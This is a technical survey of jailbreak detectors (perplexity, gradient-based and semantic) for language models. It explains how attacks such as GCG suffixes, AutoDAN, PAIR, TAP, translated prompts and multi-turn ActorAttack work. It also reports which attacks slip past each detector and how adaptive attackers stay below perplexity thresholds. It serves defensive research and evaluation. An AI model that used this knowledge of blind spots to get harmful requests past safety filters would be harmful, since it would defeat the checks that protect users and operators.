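# Detecting jailbreak prompts by perplexity, gradients and meaning: what each kind of detector catches, misses and wrongly blocks

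## Jailbreak prompts, detectors and how detectors are scored

A jailbreak prompt is a text that a person or a program writes to make a large language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with fraud, malware or a weapon. One common safeguard is a detector, a separate check that blocks prompts that look like attacks before the model answers. Much of the research concerns three families of detector, which look for different signs of an attack. Perplexity filters flag text that a language model rates as improbable, on the assumption that attacks look unnatural. Gradient-based detectors flag prompts that change the model's internal calculations in a way thought to be characteristic of attacks. Semantic detectors use a classifier or a second language model to determine what a prompt asks for, on the assumption that an attack has a harmful meaning whatever its wording.

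Each view holds for some attacks and fails for others, so a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which attacks a test includes and how the testers count hits and mistakes.

### How a model comes to refuse, and where a detector sits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the tokens before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three together have a probability of 0.18. Perplexity filters apply the same calculation to text the model did not write, such as a user's prompt.

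A model trained on text from the web can continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it responds to harmful requests with a stock apology followed by a "no", which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) calls a refusal message. This safety training makes the opening tokens of a refusal far more probable than those of a compliant answer. It works well on plain requests but less well on unusual ones. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, traces the many jailbreak strategies to abilities that a model needs for ordinary work, such as completing a text, following instructions and handling many languages. Developers cannot simply remove those abilities,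 which is one reason to put a check outside the model.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own detector, describes the usual arrangement. The detector sits between the user and the protected model and gives each prompt a score. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the user receives a standard safe reply and the protected model never runs. Otherwise, the model answers the prompt as it normally would.

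An output detector examines the model's answer before the user sees it. Its task is easier than an input detector's because a harmful answer tends to be harmful in plain words, but it has to wait for the model to produce one. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, adds a position between the two, during the model's own processing. It places gradient-based methods there because they need access to the model's internals. These methods still judge the prompt before any answer reaches the user, so they are alternatives to perplexity filters and semantic detectors that work on the input.

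### The traces that attacks leave

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method that leaves the most conspicuous trace. GCG appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a program adjusts step by step, to the unchanged harmful request. The program scores each candidate suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun that way tends to carry on. To find promising changes, it uses the gradient, the direction and rate at which the score moves when the input changes slightly. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and ran the search for 500 steps. The score doesn't reward readability, so the resulting prompt is usually a normal sentence followed by highly improbable text that looks like gibberish.

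GCG mattered because its suffixes were effective and transferred to other models. A single suffix made Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial models that were not part of the search. Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes succeeded, and by that measure they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. These models date from 2023 and the figures are now out of date, but GCG's odd-looking suffixes remain the standard test case for detectors.

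Automated attacks can produce readable prompts. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept essentially the same score as GCG but changed the search. The program starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote, has a language model reword them, and then runs a genetic algorithm, which recombines the better candidates over many rounds. The text stays readable because every step works with whole sentences or near-synonyms. Liu and colleagues measured this by perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model. Perplexity rises as a text becomes less probable. The human-written starting prompt had a perplexity of about 23, and prompts from the stronger version of AutoDAN had between 39 and 54, depending on the model under attack. GCG prompts had between 459 and 1,532.

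Two other methods produce readable text by having one language model attack another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacker uses the answer and score to revise the prompt. PAIR often succeeds in fewer than twenty attempts, while the GCG runs in the same comparison used around 256,000 queries per request. TAP, introduced in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), follows several lines of revision at once and drops weak candidates before they reach the target; PAIR is roughly a single branch of that tree. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted prompts with a natural meaning partly because perplexity filters easily catch prompts without one. Both methods produce fluent messages that put a persuasive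 or fictional frame around a harmful aim.

Papers differ on what to call these methods. Wang and colleagues use "optimisation-based" for GCG, AutoDAN and similar searches, and class PAIR and TAP as "generation-based". In a broader sense, the term covers any jailbreak prompt found by an automated search that scores candidates against a model, which includes all four methods. This sense fits Lin and colleagues' treatment of automated attacks as search problems that differ in search space, objective and allowed moves. It also distinguishes whether a program optimised a prompt from whether the prompt looks strange. Detector papers sometimes conflate the two, although only GCG, of these four methods, reliably produces strange text.

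Human-written role-play prompts are older than any of them. In 2022, chatbot users began sharing prompts that ask the model to play a character with no restrictions. The best known are the "Do Anything Now" series. These prompts use ordinary, if theatrical, language. Like the output of AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, they are fluent jailbreaks, which a detector cannot identify by spelling or syntax.

Some attacks change how they deliver the request instead of wrapping it in a story. *DrAttack* (2024) breaks a harmful request into sub-phrases, whereas earlier methods treated it as a single unit. Each sub-phrase looks harmless on its own, and the harmful meaning appears only when the model puts them back together.

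Translated prompts contain even fewer signs of an attack. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the English versions and to about 15% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, languages with little text on the web. For GPT-4 the figures were about 1% and 10%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that concentrated on English. The prompts are not disguised, so the language is the only sign a detector could use, and someone who speaks Bengali could send one without intending an attack.

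ActorAttack (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*), later renamed ActorBreaker, leaves the hardest trace to find. It spreads a harmful aim over up to five questions about people, books or events connected with the subject, each a little closer to the target than the last. Averaged over six models of the time, it succeeded on 77.7% of requests, against 20.5% for GCG. No single message need contain anything objectionable, so a detector that examines one message at a time may find nothing. Even a detector that reads the whole conversation has to recognise that the questions are moving towards a harmful aim.

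### Scoring a detector

Testers run a detector on a set of jailbreak prompts and a set of harmless ones and count how many of each it blocks. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts that it blocks. The pass rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that it lets through, so the two rates add up to 100%. The benign refusal rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

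All these rates depend on the threshold. Take an invented detector that scores prompts from 0 to 100, and test it on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless ones:

| Threshold | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Jailbreak prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 50 | 85 | 15 | 10 |
| 30 | 97 | 3 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 25 more attacks but blocks 8 more harmless prompts. Lowering it to 30 stops only 12 more attacks and blocks another 20 harmless prompts. Because some jailbreak prompts score lower than some harmless ones, separating them correctly would require a better score, not a different threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack does and on how rare attacks are, since harmless prompts far outnumber them in ordinary traffic.

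A detection rate is of little use without a benign refusal rate. QGuard, one of the detectors Zhang and colleagues tested, is an extreme case. It blocked all the jailbreak prompts in six attack sets, but it also blocked nearly every harmless prompt, so it did about as well as blocking every prompt would have.

Researchers set thresholds in different ways. Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without attacks. The filter therefore let through ordinary wording, however harmful, and flagged only text with higher perplexity than any of those requests. Zhang and colleagues used the midpoint of their scale. Neither choice is wrong, but differences between the published results of two detectors may partly reflect their thresholds.

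Papers most often quote the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that get past every defence and draw a harmful answer. It differs from the pass rate because the protected model has defences of its own. Wang and colleagues formally define an attack as successful if the detector allows the prompt and the model's answer counts as harmful. In the invented example, 15 of the 100 jailbreak prompts get through at a threshold of 50. If the model refuses 11 of them and gives harmful answers to the other 4, the pass rate is 15% and the attack success rate is 4%.

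In real tests, the gap between the number of prompts a detector misses and the number that succeed can be much wider. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter let through all 100 AutoDAN prompts, of which 2 succeeded. The attack success rate was also 2% with no detector, so the filter contributed nothing. Of 100 GCG prompts, the filter let 62 through and 10 succeeded, compared with 13 without the filter. It blocked 38 prompts but prevented only three harmful answers, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

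The pass rate is therefore usually more informative for comparing detectors, and an attack success rate needs to be read alongside the rate for the undefended model. But the pass rate counts every attack prompt, including the many that no longer work. In the same experiment, 92% of the 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts failed against the undefended model. Letting those through did no harm there, though it might with a weaker model.

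Attack success rates also depend on the model and on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues reported that AutoDAN succeeded on about 61% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with the 2% on its successor, but the two experiments also used different requests and judges. Early work often used a keyword test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. This test also counts off-topic answers as successes. For GCG on the open model Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 97% with the keyword test and 88% when a language model checked whether the answer addressed the request.

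Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. Agreement ranged from 66% to 88% and was highest for GPT-4. A keyword judge taken from the GCG work wrongly counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, did so for only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard for their experiments because they preferred to undercount successes, so their success rates are probably too low. A pass rate avoids this problem because it records only whether the detector blocked the prompt, so nobody has to grade an answer.

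## Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose text is too improbable, regardless of what they ask for. Researchers proposed these filters within weeks of GCG's publication in 2023, and the argument for them depends on how GCG's search works.

GCG can put any of tens of thousands of tokens at each position in the suffix, but only a small fraction of them could plausibly follow the preceding words in ordinary writing. The search doesn't favour that fraction, so it almost always produces text no one would write. A language model is trained to predict real writing, so it gives such text a low probability. The filter can therefore catch new suffixes, which a list of known attacks would miss.

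### From probabilities to a score

For a text of t tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) / t )

Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so if every token in a text had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

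Because the score is an average, ordinary text can dilute a strange passage. The numbers in this table are invented. The first three rows describe a request of 60 ordinary tokens to which an attacker adds a suffix of 20 improbable ones:

| Text | Tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Request with suffix | 80 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Window inside the suffix | 10 | 9 | 8,100 |
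| Short harmless query | 4 | 7 | 1,100 |

The suffix raises the whole prompt's perplexity only from 20 to 90. A filter that scored whole prompts against a threshold of 1,000 would let this attack through and block the harmless query. If the request were 600 tokens long, the same suffix would raise the perplexity only to 24.

Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. In the example, the window inside the suffix scores 8,100 however long the request is. But harmless prompts also contain odd stretches, such as a list of surnames or a line of code, and with windowing any one of them can get the whole prompt flagged. A long window mixes a short suffix with the ordinary words around it, while a very short one reacts to single rare words.

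### The first tests on GCG

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five open chat models of about seven billion parameters, and each model scored the prompts sent to it. They set the whole-prompt threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. They set the windowed threshold at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the same collection.

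At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any of the five models, and none passed the windowed filter. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco, the two models that the search had targeted.

This is a much better result than Zhang and colleagues later reported for a perplexity filter, which let 62 of 100 GCG prompts through. The two tests used different models, suffixes and thresholds, and it is hard to say which of these differences explains the gap. Near-perfect detection of GCG therefore depends on the particular setup, not just on using perplexity.

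To measure how often the filters block ordinary prompts, Jain and colleagues ran them on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions for comparing chatbots. Averaged across models, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rates varied widely with the model used to score the prompts. The whole-prompt filter blocked under 3% with Falcon and 11% with Vicuna, and the windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco.

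Some everyday instructions have higher perplexity than every harmful request in AdvBench, probably because AdvBench consists of short, tidy English commands that resemble one another, whereas people ask chatbots for all sorts of things. A threshold based on AdvBench can therefore flag harmless prompts written in other styles. Jain and colleagues considered it "untenable" to drop about one harmless prompt in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

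Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for a suffix that makes the model comply while keeping perplexity low. The more weight they gave to low perplexity, the less effective the attack became. At the highest weight they considered usable, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and adding the suffix was little more effective than making the harmful request alone. Shorter suffixes were harder to catch, though this depended on the length of the window.

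Jain and colleagues found this surprising, since attacks on image classifiers usually overcome this kind of defence easily. An image attack can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but a text attack has to swap whole tokens, so it has fewer ways to satisfy two aims at once. They attributed the result to the weak search methods of the time and warned that better ones might appear.

### Short prompts and the value of length

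In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested the idea on a much larger and more varied set of harmless text. They used GPT-2 to score every prompt, whichever model it targeted. They generated 1,407 GCG prompts for 67 harmful aims and collected about 175,000 harmless ones, including conversations with GPT-4, questions about encyclopedia passages, science problems and requests involving Python code.

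Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and every one that Alon and Kamfonas considered a real attack scored above 200. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially ones containing foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Gemini models from instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved text, adds web addresses to the list.

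Such texts score high for two reasons. First, GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages, so it is poor at predicting text that was rare on those pages, such as a formula or a sentence in Finnish, which may be ordinary to the person who typed it. Second, the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little or no context for them, and in a short text those tokens make up most of the average.

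A single rare word also raises perplexity more in a short text. Suppose the rare word is one token with a loss of 16, and every other token has a loss of 4. In a four-token query, the average loss is 7 and the perplexity is about 1,100. In a 40-token message, the average is 4.3 and the perplexity is about 74. Alon and Kamfonas found that perplexity was undefined for one-token messages such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue", because GPT-2 had no earlier token from which to predict the only token.

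A GCG prompt, by contrast, cannot be very short, because it contains a whole request followed by a suffix. A perplexity of 1,100 therefore means little in a four-token message but is suspicious in a 40-token one. Alon and Kamfonas used this by training a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier was a set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it could learn that high perplexity matters only above a certain length.

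They judged the result by its F2 score, which combines precision, the share of blocked prompts that really are attacks, with recall, another name for the detection rate. The general formula is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. A detector with 95% recall and 80% precision has an F2 of about 92%, while one with 80% recall and 95% precision has about 83%. With β at 1, the two would have the same score.

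The classifier reached an F2 of 94.2% on test prompts it had not trained on. A plain perplexity threshold of 1,000, close to the best single threshold found, reached 87.2% but missed roughly a tenth of the GCG prompts. A threshold of 400 caught more of them but blocked more harmless text, and its F2 was 83.3%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test. Without the human-written jailbreak prompts, its F2 was 99.1%, so nearly everything it blocked must have been an attack.

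That is a large improvement from one extra number, but the test was fairly easy. All the GCG prompts came from one search program, run with its default settings against one model. Each harmful request also had about 20 suffixes, so prompts that shared a request, and therefore had similar lengths, probably appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier's boundary might fit longer or shorter attacks less well. Alon and Kamfonas also note that their harmless data came from published collections, which do not cover the full range of what people send to chatbots.

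The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in the test set, whose perplexity and length were similar to those of harmless prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a later audit, found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluent jailbreak attempts. Changing the threshold does not help, because these attacks lack the high perplexity that the filter detects.

### Labelling each token

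A filter that blocks a whole prompt doesn't show which part looked wrong. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead label each token as ordinary or adversarial. Their method compares a penalty for each label. The penalty for labeling a token ordinary is its loss under GPT-2. The penalty for labeling it adversarial is the same for every token, because the method treats adversarial tokens as drawn by an attacker at random from all printable tokens.

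Picking the cheaper label for each token separately works badly, since normal text contains rare words too. Hu and colleagues therefore add a charge for every change of label between neighbouring tokens. The method looks for the set of labels with the lowest total:

total cost = cost of every token under its label + λ × number of label changes + μ × number of adversarial labels

The default value of λ is 20. The default value of μ is −1, which makes adversarial labels slightly cheaper.

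Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens. A random choice among them has a loss of 10.8, so an adversarial label adds 9.8 to the total loss once μ is included. If an unusual surname in the middle of a sentence has a loss of 13, labeling it adversarial would reduce the total by 3.2, but the two label changes would add 40, so the method labels it ordinary. If a prompt ends in 20 tokens with a loss of 13 each, labeling them all adversarial reduces the total by 64 and the single label change adds only 20, so the method labels the whole run as an attack.

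When λ is zero, the method labels each token independently, and when λ is very high, it gives the whole prompt one label, much as a whole-prompt filter does. At values in between, the method uses the data to find where a suspicious stretch starts and ends, so nobody has to fix a window length in advance. The calculation is quick because the program finds the best labels in one forward and one backward pass. A second version of the algorithm uses the same costs to calculate how likely each token, and the prompt as a whole, is to be part of an attack.

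Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 GCG prompts and 107 plain requests. Both classified every prompt correctly, even with the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and runs without a graphics processor. At the default settings, they labelled about 98% of the suffix tokens correctly, and about 89% of the tokens they labelled adversarial belonged to a suffix. With Llama 2 models in place of GPT-2 and settings tuned for each model, both figures rose above 99%.

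The perfect scores show that the method can find where a GCG suffix begins, but they give almost no information about how often it would block a real user. The plain requests in the test came from the same source as the attacks and were full English sentences, mostly harmful requests without a suffix. The test contained none of the code, foreign-language text or one-line replies that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas. Hu and colleagues say that the method assumes attacks have high perplexity and come in unbroken runs.

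### Counting pairs of tokens

The scores in all these filters depend on the language model that computes them. A perplexity of 500 under GPT-2 is not equivalent to 500 under Vicuna, and neither number is enough to tell why a text scored as it did. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) replaces the neural network with a table of n-gram counts.

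An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and their filter uses runs of two, or bigrams. It estimates the probability of a token from how often that token follows the one before it in a large body of text. If "of" appears 1,000 times and "the" follows it 250 times, "the" has a probability of 0.25 after "of". The perplexity formula stays the same, but the scores no longer depend on which chatbot the filter protects, and anyone can look up the pairs that made a prompt score high.

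Boreiko and colleagues calculate this perplexity over windows of eight tokens and set the threshold at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of real text through. The threshold is so high because a bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one, and so often gives sensible continuations a low probability. It corresponds to an average loss of about 10.6, so a window fails only when its tokens have a typical probability below about one in 38,000. Jain and colleagues' threshold had a known relation to harmful requests, but its effect on harmless ones was unknown. Boreiko and colleagues start instead from the share of real text that the filter should accept, which seems more sensible for a service with many ordinary users.

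The filter was mainly a way to compare attacks fairly. Many researchers who develop attacks already try to keep their prompts readable, but they measure readability with different models and set different limits. Boreiko and colleagues gave every attack the same limit and adapted existing methods to stay within it.

The adapted attacks still worked. The most encouraging of the 2023 results was that an attacker who aimed for low perplexity lost nearly all the benefit of the suffix. Jain and colleagues had warned that this might not hold once search methods improved, and it did not. A perplexity limit still rules out the strangest suffixes and can make attacks harder, but it is not safe to assume that an attack that gets past the filter is harmless.

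### Adding up small changes

Even if an attacker keeps every window below the threshold, a filter might still detect a small, lasting change in the text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) base a detector on this idea in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. It uses a method from industrial quality control, where inspectors care more about a machine drifting from its normal setting than about single bad readings.

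The detector tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Unlike loss, entropy depends only on the probabilities the model assigns beforehand, not on which token actually appears. It is 0 when one token is certain and 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that suffixes from automated searches often raise entropy for a long stretch, even when their overall perplexity looks normal, possibly because an attacker who wants readable text has more tokens to choose from where many are plausible.

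The procedure has three steps:

1. The detector measures entropy across the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It takes the median as the normal level and calculates the usual spread around it.
2. For each token in the user's message, it calculates how far the entropy lies above or below normal, in units of that spread.
3. It adds these values to a running total, which goes back to zero whenever it would turn negative. If the total reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

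In harmless text, values above and below normal tend to cancel out. Because the running total can't fall below zero, a sequence of +1, −2, +0.5 and −1 gives totals of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. If a suffix keeps entropy 2 above normal, the total reaches 44 after 22 tokens, roughly the level that triggers an alarm in the paper's examples on Llama-2-7B. The detector can also estimate where the suffix began from the last point where the total was zero.

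Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran a much harder test than the earlier ones. For each of six open models, they assembled 1,012 attack prompts from five search methods, including GCG, the genetic AutoDAN and a separate method also called AutoDAN. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them multilingual questions and half general instructions. They deliberately matched these prompts' perplexity distribution to that of the more fluent attacks, which made whole-prompt perplexity useless for telling harmless prompts from attacks.

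The table gives F1 scores, which weigh precision and recall equally. For the windowed filter, it uses whichever window length worked best on each model:

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
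| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A detector that blocked every prompt would score 0.67, since half of the prompts are attacks. Windowed perplexity does better because even fairly fluent suffixes contain improbable stretches. The change-point detector scores at most 0.08 higher than windowed perplexity, and almost no higher on Vicuna-7B. It also locates the attack better. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of its alarms fell inside a suffix, and the rest were on harmless prompts. For windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of alarms fell cleanly inside a suffix.

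Entropy matters less than the running total. On Llama-2-7B, replacing entropy with ordinary token losses in the running total raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.87. Scoring single tokens without a running total gave 0.73 for losses and 0.70 for entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. The results suggest that older filters lost useful information by looking at only one average or one window at a time.

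The improvement is less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold without using one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the detector's lead disappeared. Its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many families they included, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. The scores are low partly because each test contained fewer attacks, and the comparison favours the windowed filter because its window length was chosen in hindsight as the best for each case. A more sensitive setting of the detector restored a lead of 0.02 to 0.03. Testing on an excluded family is probably more relevant to a real service, which will face attacks that its developers did not have when they set the threshold.

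False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, again with harmless prompts matched to the attacks, the detector caught 84% of attacks and blocked 29% of harmless prompts. A windowed filter caught 82% and blocked 37%. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity, the detector blocked 18% of them and the windowed filter blocked 99%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, and ordinary traffic would contain many easier ones. But a service could hardly reject messages at such rates, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using the detector first and sending suspicious prompts to a semantic check.

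The detector also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal, and it needs recalibrating if the kind of harmless traffic changes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim success only for suffixes that a search program adds to a request. They leave for later work attacks that are placed at the start of a prompt or hidden in documents that the model retrieves.

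## Gradient similarity to known unsafe prompts

Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks because they score only a prompt's wording. GradSafe (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses gradients to measure a prompt's effect inside the protected model. It calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make the model comply with the prompt, and blocks the prompt if that change resembles the change for known unsafe prompts.

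Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model Xie and colleagues used, has about seven billion. A training step calculates the loss on a text and the gradient of that loss for every parameter, then changes the parameters slightly to make the text more probable. GradSafe calculates the gradient but doesn't change the parameters. GCG instead calculates gradients for the tokens of the prompt, because an attacker can change the prompt but not the model.

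### From the reply "Sure" to a score

GradSafe needs four reference prompts. Xie and colleagues used two safe ones, which ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets, and two unsafe ones, a request for fake news and a role-play jailbreak prompt. The procedure has five steps, and the first four happen only once:

1. The program pairs each reference prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient of the loss on that reply.
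2. It cuts the gradient into slices. A model's parameters sit in large tables, and each row and each column of a table is one slice. Llama-2-7B-Chat has about 2.5 million of them.
3. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts and stores the average as the unsafe reference.
4. It compares all four prompts with this reference and keeps only the slices where the unsafe prompts resemble it much more than the safe ones do.
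5. It pairs each new prompt with "Sure", calculates the gradient on the kept slices, and averages their similarities to the reference. If the average exceeds 0.25, it blocks the prompt.

The measure of similarity is the cosine, which for two lists of numbers a and b is:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying every entry in a list by ten doesn't change the cosine, so the score depends on a gradient's direction and not its size.

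In step 4, the program subtracts the safe prompts' average similarity from the unsafe prompts' average and keeps a slice if the difference is above 1. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a slice passes only if the safe prompts' average is below zero. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed, roughly 200,000 slices in total.

Here is an invented model with two slices of two parameters each:

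| Prompt | Gradient, slice A | Similarity | Gradient, slice B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reference 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| Unsafe reference 2 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (−1, 3) | 0.95 |
| Safe reference 1 | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | (4, −3) | −0.60 |
| Safe reference 2 | (−4, 3) | −0.80 | (3, −4) | −0.80 |
| New prompt X | (4, 3) | 0.80 | (12, 5) | 0.38 |
| New prompt Y | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | (3, 4) | 0.80 |

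The references are the averages of the two unsafe gradients, (2, 0) in slice A and (0, 3) in slice B. The gap is 0.89 − (−0.70) = 1.59 in slice A and 1.65 in slice B, so the program keeps both slices. For prompt X, the cosine is (4 × 2 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 2) = 0.80 in slice A and 0.38 in slice B. Its score is the average of the two, 0.59, so the detector blocks it. Prompt Y's gradient closely resembles the reference in slice B but not in slice A. Its score is 0.10, so it passes.

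### What the score measures

Safety training makes "Sure" an unlikely reply to a harmful request. Making it likely again would mean undoing some of that training, and Xie and colleagues conjecture that this involves similar changes to the same parameters whatever the request is about. The model has not been trained to refuse a request for a cake recipe, so the gradient for that request points in a different direction. If they are right, a high score means that complying with the prompt would conflict with the model's safety training.

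GradSafe uses only the loss on the reply, while a perplexity filter uses the loss on the prompt's own tokens. GradSafe therefore doesn't measure the prompt's fluency, and it could in principle catch a readable attack as easily as gibberish. The later detectors that build on GradSafe don't use gradients to measure fluency either.

The best evidence for the conjecture is a test on the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training. Xie and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe prompt scores higher than every safe one. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the area fell from 0.936 with the safety-trained model to 0.574 with the version without safety training. Random scores would give about 0.44, the share of unsafe prompts in the set, so most of the advantage over chance disappeared. GradSafe therefore depends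 on the protected model having learned to refuse, and it probably works poorly with a model with weak safety training.

When the reply was changed from "Sure" to "I'm sorry", the area was still 0.914, but with "I", which could begin either a refusal or an answer, it was only 0.687. The reply apparently has to commit the model to complying or refusing, but which of the two it is matters much less.

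Individual cases suggest that the score also depends on a prompt's topic. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports that GradSafe flagged a question about how to whittle a knife but missed a version in which the user wanted to use the knife to kill someone. A score that measured only conflict with safety training would have flagged the second prompt and not the first.

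GradSafe may also miss jailbreaks that succeed. If a GCG suffix has worked, "Sure" may already be a likely reply, and the gradient may be small. The cosine ignores size, so a small gradient can still score highly if it points in a similar direction to the unsafe reference, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) instead uses the size of a gradient, without a stored unsafe reference.

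### Results on unsafe prompts

Besides XSTest, Xie and colleagues used ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users with labels for toxicity. They compared GradSafe with Llama Guard, which Meta built by fine-tuning the same Llama-2-7B on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses, with OpenAI's moderation service, and with two chat models that they simply asked whether each prompt was safe. The chat models gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so they have no area:

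| Detector | ToxicChat: area | Precision | Recall | XSTest: area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.936 | 0.856 | 0.950 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.744 | 0.396 | 0.889 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.604 | 0.815 | 0.145 | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.430 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | 0.475 | 0.831 | – | 0.878 | 0.970 |
| Llama-2, asked directly | – | 0.241 | 0.822 | – | 0.509 | 0.990 |

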